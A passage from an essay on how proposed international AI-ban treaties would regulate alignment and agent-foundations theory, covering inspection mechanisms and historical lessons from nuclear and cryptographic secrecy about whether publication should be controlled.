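| A theorem that solves the shutdown problem | Unclear | Probably unrestricted |
| A fast approximation of logical induction | Restricted | Officials decide |
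| A method for extracting an agent's world model | Depends on its use | Depends on its use |
| A transparent replacement for gradient descent | Probably restricted | Officials decide |

Suppose first that a mathematician solves the shutdown problem. If her theorem applies to any agent, it would be hard to classify as research into a particular kind of AI. If it applies only to agents that reason by explicit proof, an official could more easily say that it concerns a paradigm beyond machine learning, and the book treaty would then restrict it. The November agreement is less likely to restrict her work, because the theorem doesn't make an agent more capable. An official could still argue that it advances the world toward ASI by making governments less afraid to build it. The phrase "materially advance" is vague enough to allow that argument, though this seems a strained reading of a rule about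 research.

A fast approximation of logical induction would be an actual algorithm and would fit the treaty's broad definition of AI. If it didn't learn as neural networks do, it would also clearly fall under the book treaty's clause on other paradigms. The book treaty itself would restrict the work, and officials would decide only whether to ban it.

Under the November agreement they would have to decide both. The programmer could point out that her algorithm is a tool for mathematicians, and that the agreement exempts research for specific purposes, including scientific discovery. But the exemption applies only if the research doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities, and reasoning under uncertainty is a very general capability. None of the agreement's specific examples of restricted research quite fits her algorithm either. The closest is methods for training general-purpose systems,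 and she might attach her algorithm to a finished model without more training. But the notes also count advances in how a model runs after training as algorithmic progress, so officials who relied on them might restrict her work even though the article's example doesn't mention it.

The third result would make it possible to extract knowledge from real agents, as Richens and colleagues did in a world of 20 states. How the draft bans classified the paper would depend on how other people used it. Inspectors could use the method to check an agent's plans. The book treaty would probably allow this, because its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques that don't change a trained model, such as prompting. But a group could also use the extracted knowledge to produce training data for a second agent, and the same definition includes data generation. The November agreement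 would also cover this use if it made the second agent dramatically cheaper to train.

Both drafts base restrictions on what research does for capabilities or verification, and neither includes a test of whether it does more for safety. The book treaty would restrict a method that helped inspectors a great deal and builders a little if its effect on builders fitted one of the five descriptions. Officials could consider the method's benefits when choosing between Controlled and Banned, since they have no fixed criterion for that choice, but they wouldn't have to.

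In 2018, MIRI was looking for a transparent replacement for gradient descent. The treaty that accompanies Soares and Yudkowsky's book expressly includes optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, in its definition of methods for creating frontier models. If the new optimizer worked better than gradient descent, the treaty would restrict it. If it was slower and produced no better models, that clause would not apply, and the treaty would restrict it only if it was different enough to count as a new paradigm. Either way, the treaty could have put Soares and Yudkowsky's own earlier project under official supervision.

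Research on a slower but more transparent method would have a better chance of being allowed under the November agreement, since the method would not reduce the computation needed. Even if the research were allowed, training runs above 10²² operations could use the method only if it were on the agreement's whitelist of approved AI techniques. Inspectors from the United States and China check the code before each of these runs begins. The whitelist would also make it much harder for a law-abiding company to keep improving its approved models by adopting whatever theorists publish, but it would not stop a violator who trains in secret.

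### How inspectors would check

Rules about research work only as well as they can be checked, and Scher has catalogued 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are meant to find or deter covert projects. Twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities because they could plausibly carry out banned research. Five monitor how known chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous AI systems, algorithms and data from spreading.

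Inspectors could monitor much of a theorist's work at a declared organization. An AI system could screen research documents as well as code and experiment logs, and report apparent violations without showing inspectors the details. Full-time auditors could work in the building, and monitoring software could run on staff computers. If the authorities still feared evasion, they could require researchers to work in secure rooms without their own phones or laptops. Several employees from different divisions might also have to sign a statement that no banned research was under way. Scher notes that signed statements would be cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary.

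Under two of the mechanisms, the authorities could require researchers in high-risk fields to register their plans before starting and to submit their results before publishing. Scher counts people as high-risk if, for instance, their lawful work is Controlled or resembles banned research, so a theorist might have to do both. He thinks software could make the reviews fast. Computer scientists would still have to give up some habits, such as developing their code in public.

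Scher admits that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and take away an excuse from deliberate ones. With theory, prediction is still difficult after the work is finished, as it was with AIXI.

A more capable automated reviewer might do better, but it would have to be good at AI research to see that a theorem suggests a new design for an agent. The non-proliferation mechanisms in Scher's catalogue are partly meant to prevent anyone from developing or spreading AI systems with that skill. The authorities could keep one such system under heavy guard, or use a weaker one and accept that it would miss the subtler applications. The weaker system would probably detect explicit algorithms more reliably than dangerous concepts.

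### Work done on paper

Inspectors have less evidence to go on when a theorist has not declared her work. Scher calls clusters of fewer than eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. Clusters that small were enough for many of the innovations in Barnett's study. A mathematician with a notebook buys no chips, uses no unusual amount of electricity and doesn't need to employ anyone.

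The measures that could affect a theorist all involve oversight of people. Under both drafts, governments would keep in touch with researchers in areas adjacent to restricted work, and international officials could interview them and monitor where they are employed. The book treaty would also let officials monitor their whereabouts, a power the November agreement drops. Agent foundations would very likely count as an adjacent area, so its theorists might have to answer officials' questions even if every theorem they proved was lawful.

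Scher and colleagues argue that this is feasible because few enough people are involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. But most of those people build and test systems, and a violator looking for a new approach to AI might recruit a logician who has never attended an AI conference. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project to develop another kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

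Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work are probably the best ways to find covert projects. Officials could offer informants anonymity, money, and asylum for their families. Under the November agreement, contracts could not stop anyone from reporting a violation, so an institute that kept its research private, as MIRI did in 2018, could not use a nondisclosure agreement to silence its staff. It could still leave employees with little to report by forbidding them to ask what their colleagues are working on. Whistleblowing is also less likely to expose someone who works entirely alone, since she has no colleagues to report her.

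Officials could also search homes and computers. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas, which leaves evidence. A theorist's notes may be all of her work, but an inspector would have to recognize what they are. A page of definitions about agents could be lawful alignment research, banned research or the beginnings of both. Asking the theorist wouldn't necessarily help, since she may not know. The catalogue includes polygraphs, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening, and even a perfect one could reveal only what she believed about her work.

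Rogue academics might publish openly, which would make their papers easy for officials to find online. But by then someone violating the ban may already have a copy. Monitoring public research can identify who broke the rules and deter others, but it can't take back ideas that people have already read.

Monitoring chips would reveal a theoretical idea only when somebody used it. Scher especially values one monitoring mechanism, in which inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for previously unknown methods. If a group secretly developed a better training method and then borrowed a large monitored cluster to apply it, inspectors would detect the unfamiliar code. This would not help against a state that did both the research and the training in a hidden data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem for verification.

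Inspectors could monitor theoretical research more easily if AI systems did it. An agreement could require classifiers to scan all inputs and outputs of models on monitored chips, including attempts to prove theorems about agents. Inspectors couldn't monitor a human mathematician's thoughts that way, and Scher argues that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensively monitoring people. But a model needs relatively few chips to run, and some smaller models run on ordinary consumer hardware. If models of that size became good enough to do theory, a violator could run copies of them on unmonitored hardware.

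## What earlier controls on scientific publication achieved

Scientists and governments have tried to keep research from rivals before, and the notes to the book treaty's *Article VIII* cite some American examples. Nuclear physics and cryptography are the most useful cases because many of the secrets eventually came out, so historians can compare what one side withheld with what the other found on its own. In 1975, biologists instead restricted dangerous experiments but went on publishing.

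### The physicists' silence

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a weapon for years and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews.

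Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" By mid-March his group had found that splitting uranium does release neutrons, and German troops had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group promised to cooperate.

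Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. If his group waited and others didn't, it might lose the credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. He also thought the news was already out, because an American press release had wrongly presented a harmless result as the important one. In April 1939 his group published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support the research.

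A second attempt worked better. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on the subject, without government help. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names.

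Breit succeeded partly because France was falling to the German army as he wrote his letters. One leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Theorists under an AI ban might not feel the same urgency, especially if the ban seemed to be working.

### The graphite measurements

The most famous secret from this period was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found in spring 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so the result meant that graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold it, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably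 have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They used modern data to recalculate the measurements in the original wartime reports. The figures below are in millibarns, a unit for how readily atoms absorb neutrons.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
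| Ordinary American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purified American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The German figure was about a fifth too high because physicists on both sides used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. But the German graphite was still unsuitable, because it contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months, and the German army knew of his finding when it gave up on graphite in February 1942. The army thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make, and the coke used to make graphite was in very short supply. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and ran their furnaces hotter.

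Fermi's secret figure was 3.0, the value Werner Heisenberg had predicted for the German army in December 1939. Publishing it would have confirmed what a leading German physicist already expected. It might have made the Germans search harder for pure graphite, but it wouldn't have supplied the coke needed to make it. Publication would therefore probably have helped Germany much less than Weart believed. Wellerstein (2013) warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that Allied secrecy worked.

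Secrecy also hindered research within the German project. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Walther Bothe, who had made the 1941 measurement, apparently never heard directly about Hanle's boron result. Park and colleagues calculate that with that result and a better scattering value, Bothe would have calculated a value of 5.0 for pure carbon, almost exactly the figure the Americans were using by 1942.

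Szilard's colleagues had less success in withholding an idea. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself split. This element, plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay his paper, but in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in the process because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. By July the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had told the German army that a reactor could produce a new nuclear explosive. Theorists studying AI agents could easily make the Berkeley physicists' mistake and publish a result without noticing that it would help people build them.

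### Silence as a signal

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, was serving in the air force when he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing papers on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries were secretly building a bomb, and in 1941 and 1942 he wrote to senior scientists, officials and Stalin himself. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, the government's science representative recalled these letters as one of the essential reasons for the Soviet bomb project.

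Flerov was right about the bomb, but his letters may have mattered less than this suggests. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter sent to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* points out that Soviet spies had also reported the Allied effort soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Even before that, the physicist V. A. Maslov had used research mostly published abroad to argue for military work on atomic energy in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941). The missing papers were at most one reason the government restarted the research in September 1942.

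Flerov had another clue. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as recalling that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Outsiders learn the most from researchers' silence when it is selective and begins suddenly. If theorists who had published on every aspect of agency stopped writing about planning, a violator would know to investigate planning. MIRI's rule of withholding almost everything reveals less, because its silence on a subject doesn't mean that it has found something dangerous there.

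### Born secret

After the war, the US government published an account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which describes the 1940 work on carbon. Many scientists wanted to make more public. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in autumn 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept".

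In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress restricted all information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material unless the government declared it safe to publish. The law made no exception for private citizens who worked something out from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it.

The law's most important secret was the principle behind the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in spring 1951. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that Soviet designers reached the same principle in early 1954. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the American weapons laboratory, had already told them about part of it, an idea called radiation implosion, but they didn't see why it mattered, and neither did Teller or Ulam until 1951. The Soviets spent years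 on another American design Fuchs had described, which could never have worked.

Fuchs helped the Soviet Union much more with its first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, than with its hydrogen bomb. The atomic bomb relied on information about the American plutonium design, and Fuchs had given the Soviets a working version of that design but only an undeveloped idea for a hydrogen bomb.

Teller and Ulam's principle stayed out of public print for much longer. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an explanation of it by Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training. He had pieced the principle together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided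 whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

The court order delayed publication of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb by six months at most. It also gave readers reason to think Morland was probably right, since the government was unlikely to fight so hard to suppress a wrong guess. By then five countries had tested hydrogen bombs. The principle had stayed secret from the Soviet Union for about three years and from the general public for 28, so secrecy can hold back amateurs for much longer than a determined state.

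### Cryptography

Cryptography is closer to agent foundations than nuclear physics is, because a cryptographer can make an important discovery with pencil and paper. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997.

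Researchers in the United States rediscovered the idea independently, even though few academics worked on cryptography at the time. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976, and the next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ made little use of its head start, and other people built an industry on the idea.

Another cryptographic secret lasted longer. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to break ciphers by studying how small changes to a message affect the encrypted text. They designed an American standard cipher to resist it, but kept the technique secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. Until then, other designers didn't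 know to defend against it, and a Japanese cipher called FEAL turned out to be very vulnerable. A secret theory of how agents fail could harm safety researchers in the same way.

The NSA's staff also tried to restrain researchers outside the government. In 1977 an employee warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might violate arms-export rules. Hellman presented his students' work anyway. In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from a university computer scientist, George Davida, but withdrew both orders within months after protests. That year the Justice Department's lawyers advised that applying the export rules to scientific papers was unconstitutional.

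The NSA then tried persuasion. A committee of academics recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, so that it could ask for changes. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. The agency objected to few papers, and it couldn't stop an author who refused. A paper could also get out even if its author agreed to withhold it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to withhold a cipher design by Ralph Merkle, but John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the controls, got a copy and posted it online.

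Export rules were a stronger tool, because the government treated encryption software as a munition. In 1994 officials let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption programs, but not a disk with the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher, its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him in 1993 that he needed a licence for all three. It didn't concede that the paper was exempt until after he sued.

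In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The decision therefore never became binding precedent, although another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

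The export rules slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which mattered more to the government than keeping the mathematics secret. But they also did lasting damage, because American companies sold weakened encryption abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

### Restricting experiments at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to do riskier experiments only in more secure laboratories, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and to avoid a few experiments altogether. In 1976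 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The Asilomar scientists withheld no information. Berg's group had described the dangers in leading journals, so other biologists knew what to avoid. This openness made sense because the main danger was accidents, and people who understood the hazard had good reason to be careful. It would make less sense if someone wanted to break the rules and do the experiment.

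The restrictions also pushed research toward methods they didn't cover. When several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria, a team from Harvard had to take its human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, a method subject to lighter rules, and succeeded first, in 1978.

### What American law would allow today

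No general law lets the US government classify a theorem about agents that someone proves without government money or secrets. To stop its publication, officials would need a prior restraint, a court order that blocks speech in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War and held that the government bears a heavy burden to justify such an order. Two justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A theorem that might help someone build an agent years later, after much further work, would be very unlikely to meet that test.

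Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, but the *Progressive* case did not settle whether courts would uphold one. The government has more power over people who sign agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed it to take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former intelligence officer, had published without the review he had agreed to. Officials could therefore require review as a condition of secret government work on agents much more easily than they could impose it on an independent mathematician.

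The US government can also enforce secrecy through patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, through orders that last a year and can be renewed. Roughly 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years, and officials have issued hundreds for cryptography over the decades, according to the notes to *Article VIII*. But US law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics, and a theorist who posts her work online may never apply for a patent.

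The orders can also come too late. In January 1987 the Patent Office, acting for the US Army, imposed one on three mathematicians in Israel who had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any secret information. They had already presented the work at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order.

Export law covers some research that never leaves the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States may count as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. But the rules exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and intend to share. A 1985 presidential directive, which later administrations reaffirmed, says the government should either classify such research or leave it unrestricted.

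An institute that withholds its results by default could lose the exemption, because it doesn't intend to publish. This may not matter for most theory, which is not on the lists of controlled technology. But if the government added some AI theory to the lists, the institute would face stricter rules on hiring foreign researchers than a university that published everything.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule would not have covered openly published models or published theorems. In May 2025, days before most of the rule would have applied, the department announced that it would rescind it.

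### Principles, measurements and designs

A theory of agency consists mostly of principles, so the most relevant question is how long people have managed to keep principles secret.

| Principle | Withheld from | Who found it independently | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor can make a new bomb fuel | 1940 | Von Weizsäcker | About 2 months |
| How to build a hydrogen bomb | 1951 | Soviet designers | About 3 years |
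| A practical method of public-key cryptography | 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 to 4 years |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | Diffie and Hellman | About 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Biham and Shamir | About 16 years |

The cases only partly support the view that secrecy works for measurements and engineering details but not for principles. Alignment theorists have an interest in this view because it would justify publishing their work. Fuchs's information shows that a rival can gain more from a design than from an idea. But withholding the graphite figure, the best-known case of a withheld measurement, probably caused little delay, and IBM and the NSA kept a purely mathematical technique from other researchers for 16 years.

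These delays may also be unrepresentative. Historians can list a secret principle only after it comes out, so the table omits any that nobody has rediscovered. However, most of the rediscoveries came from people working hard on the same problem. Under an agent ban, a covert state project would be working hard on it too, but few other people might be.

The delay also matters only if a rival can use what it finds. Morland's explanation of the hydrogen bomb has been public since 1979, but no private group has built one, because that also takes nuclear material and a great deal of engineering. In AI, the nearest equivalent to nuclear material is chips. If a general agent needs thousands of them, a published theory would be nearly useless to amateurs.

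## Whether a ban would have to control the publication of alignment theory

A shortage of chips would keep most amateurs from using a theory of agency, but it would not stop a government with a hidden data centre. The case for controlling what alignment theorists publish depends on four claims:

1. Some results in alignment theory would help violators.
2. Violators would not soon get those results some other way.
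3. Controls would keep the results from them.
4. Alignment research would lose less from the controls than everyone would gain in safety.

People who accept most of these claims can still disagree about what to publish, because each claim is a matter of degree and the last one compares two quantities that nobody has measured.

### Whether violators would notice the theory

Many alignment theorists publish freely because they expect almost nobody outside their field to use what they write, a view some of them call the "nobody cares" model. Most papers have few readers, and engineers usually ignore a theoretical idea until somebody demonstrates that it works. This is reasonable, since most clever ideas fail in practice and even a good one can take months to turn into a program. On this view, a theorist can safely publish most of her work if she isn't well known outside the field and releases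 no impressive demonstration. She would still withhold the rare result that could immediately make AI systems much more capable.

The model fits ordinary engineers well, but not someone who is trying to invent a new kind of AI and knows which piece is missing. That person will search obscure papers for that piece and may recognize it without a demonstration. A ban would drive away most ordinary engineers, so people like this would make up a larger share of the remaining readers.

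Alignment theory also wouldn't stay obscure if the ban went as planned. MIRI's draft agreement would eventually direct the world's effort toward alignment, which would bring the field money, students and prestige. Papers that few outsiders read today might become textbook material, and nobody could withdraw them from circulation. Supporters of the model partly agree. They say a theorist who relies on being ignored has to stay uninteresting to outsiders until she is confident that her earlier work is safe.

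Alignment theory is also most likely to help a violator if it captures something true about how agents work, which is when it is most likely to help alignment too. So a theorist who publishes because her work probably doesn't matter will tend to be wrong when it does. She may also notice the danger late. If a new kind of agent requires twenty ideas, each of the first nineteen may look harmless, and they will already be public when she reaches the twentieth and sees what they add up to. Mathematicians regularly build on each other's unfinished theories, so a violator could build on these. Some theorists doubt this because people usually prefer to start again rather than adopt somebody else's unfinished work, which is often true in software but less so in mathematics.

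### Whether violators would get there anyway

Some people think that hiding ideas mainly harms alignment researchers, because AI companies have already tried, or will soon try, any idea a theorist is likely to have. This reasoning is less plausible under a ban, when far fewer people would be trying out ideas.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone depends on the kind of knowledge. Ready-made code mostly helps people with little skill, because experts could write it themselves after reading the paper. A deep insight mostly helps experts who were almost able to reach it themselves. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes even very capable groups.

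Alignment theorists publish many concepts but very little code, so most of their work would be of little use to an amateur. It could help a skilled state team much more if the team lacked only one idea. But such a team is also the violator most likely to discover that idea on its own or steal it, and governments have often rediscovered secret principles within a few years.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the trained parameters of its larger GPT-2 models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version that year to show that a malicious group could do the same. The case is weak evidence of how long a violator would take to find an unpublished concept, though opponents of secrecy can cite it as evidence that withholding fails, because the students were copying a model whose design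 was public. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many groups can recreate a system from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have had the paper's original insights.

A theorist might also argue that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers set this argument aside and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. If every theorist acted on the argument, they would all publish. Officials designing a ban have to consider the whole field, since their rule would apply to everyone.

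### Whether publication would help the defenders more

A result that helps violators can still be worth publishing if it gives more help to the people trying to stop them. This is common in computer security. A researcher who publishes a flaw in a program helps attackers, but the maker can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing nuclear weapons research helps defenders even less. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium, but it doesn't help other countries build defenses against a nuclear attack.

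Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were mainly thinking of abuses such as fake text and imitated voices, which exploit habits that people can't easily give up, like trusting a familiar voice. They deliberately left out the wider benefits of open science. So their conclusion isn't enough to decide what to do about theorems on agents, although their questions still apply.

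During a ban, a theory of planning would be more like the centrifuge design. A violator could use it to build an agent, and governments that obeyed the ban could not build a better one in response. A theory of how to recognize an agent would be more useful to defenders, because inspectors could apply it at once. But violators could also learn from it what to disguise. A team at the University of Washington saw a version of this problem with Grover, a program it built to write fake news articles. When the team removed the articles that its own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder for the detector to identify, unless the team trained it on many of them.

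Violators also differ from most attackers in that they probably wouldn't intend a catastrophe. A government that secretly built a superintelligence would presumably expect to control it, and the main danger is that the government would be wrong. For accidents of this kind, which Shevlane and Dafoe discuss in an appendix, the best defence is often to repair the technology itself, and researchers can delay publication until they have done so. For alignment theory, this suggests publishing results that make agents safer before results that make them more capable, even though making agents safer might also tempt more governments to build them.

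### Whether the controls would hold

Suppose twenty theorists know about a result that would be harmful to release. All of them want what is best for the world, but each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that release would do good. Only one of them has to make that mistake, so the chance that the result gets out is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. With five theorists it would be 23%, and with a hundred it would be over 99%. To bring the chance for twenty theorists down to 5%, each of them would have to be wrong in only about one case in 390.

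Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no one is selfish or biased. In their model, each person's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error, so the estimates are right on average. But the most optimistic person decides what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If release would do one unit of harm and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, each person has a 16% chance of thinking that release would be good. With four such people, the chance of a release is about 50%.

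Bostrom et al. give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom et al. credit with starting the British project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

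Discussing a result before anyone acts on it is a poor remedy for the unilateralist's curse when the idea is dangerous, because the discussion may spread the idea, and people who found it independently may not know about each other. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people can also correct for the curse on their own. A theorist should ask whether she would still favour release if she learned that everyone else who knew about the result was against it. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever her estimate of the action's value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four, so she needs some idea of how many others know.

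A review board can have the reverse problem and block too many harmless papers. If any of twenty reviewers can block a paper, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it, the board will block 64% of harmless papers. With three reviewers and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 0.7%, whether the paper is harmful or harmless. Both figures hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent, which may not be true of people who all studied with the same few teachers. A majority vote also helps only if authors accept the result, since an author who disagrees can post the paper online.

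*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often been right. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues are not sure the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle. In an earlier version of their paper, they admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to stop arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. The essay accepts that some subjects, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but says people should argue from specific harms rather than from a general rule of deference.

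That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every disputed idea, but it is a weaker reason when a result might help someone build a superintelligence, because a mistake could be permanent. But secrecy is weak when many people know something, as the 64% figure also shows. The curse is worst for ideas that many theorists have, which are also the ones a violator is most likely to find without help.

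### The time that secrecy costs

Under a cautious rule like MIRI's in 2018, results stay private until somebody makes a case for releasing them. This leaves open the option of publishing later, which matters because publication can't be undone. But other theorists can't build on a result while it is private.

AI researchers sometimes defend work that advances both alignment and capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. Soares rejects this reasoning in most cases. He distinguishes work that many people can do in parallel, such as studying the behaviour of existing systems, from work that has to be done in sequence. Finding the right concepts may take several generations of researchers, each learning the old concepts and then replacing them. Extra people can't make up for lost years of sequential work, so a result that speeds up parallel work may do more harm than good if it also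 brings dangerous AI a few years closer.

He is more favourable to agent foundations, because it is mostly work that has to be done one step after another. He still wants researchers to avoid publishing large advances that seem especially likely to bring AGI closer. His argument supports caution about such advances, but it also counts against general secrecy, because theorists who withhold results from each other waste some of the time he wants to protect. Secrecy gains time only if it delays violators more than it delays alignment theorists.

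If a ban controlled publication, theorists without rich donors would also face the drawbacks MIRI accepted in 2018, such as harder recruiting and less feedback.

### What a ban needs in order to end

Restricting the publication of alignment theory would do the most harm when governments wanted to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions for lifting it, though they say the details are open to debate. The conditions are that alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field, that there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, that strong controls prevent misuse and proliferation, and that a globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

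The first two conditions are very hard to meet with secret theory. A record of solved problems is convincing only to people who can examine the solutions. The Chinese government would be unlikely to take an American institute's word that it had solved the shutdown problem, and the American government would be just as sceptical of a Chinese institute. Software could check a secret proof but not the definitions it relies on, and finding a mistake in those definitions usually takes many critics who think differently.

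Unless governments were willing to trust a small group with access to secret research, theorists would have to publish most of the theory before the ban ended. Secrecy would then only delay publication, though the delay could still be valuable. Suppose the theory takes 30 years to develop and outside experts then need five years to check it. Violators could have the earliest results for 35 years if theorists publish as they go, but for only five if theorists publish everything once the theory is finished. But without outside checking, a mistake from the first year might go unnoticed until year 31, after theorists had built three decades of work on it.

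A longer ban is also more likely to fail. Scher and colleagues name two threats: countries outside the agreement and secret state projects inside it. Suppose the ban has a yearly chance q of failing. The chance that it survives T years is

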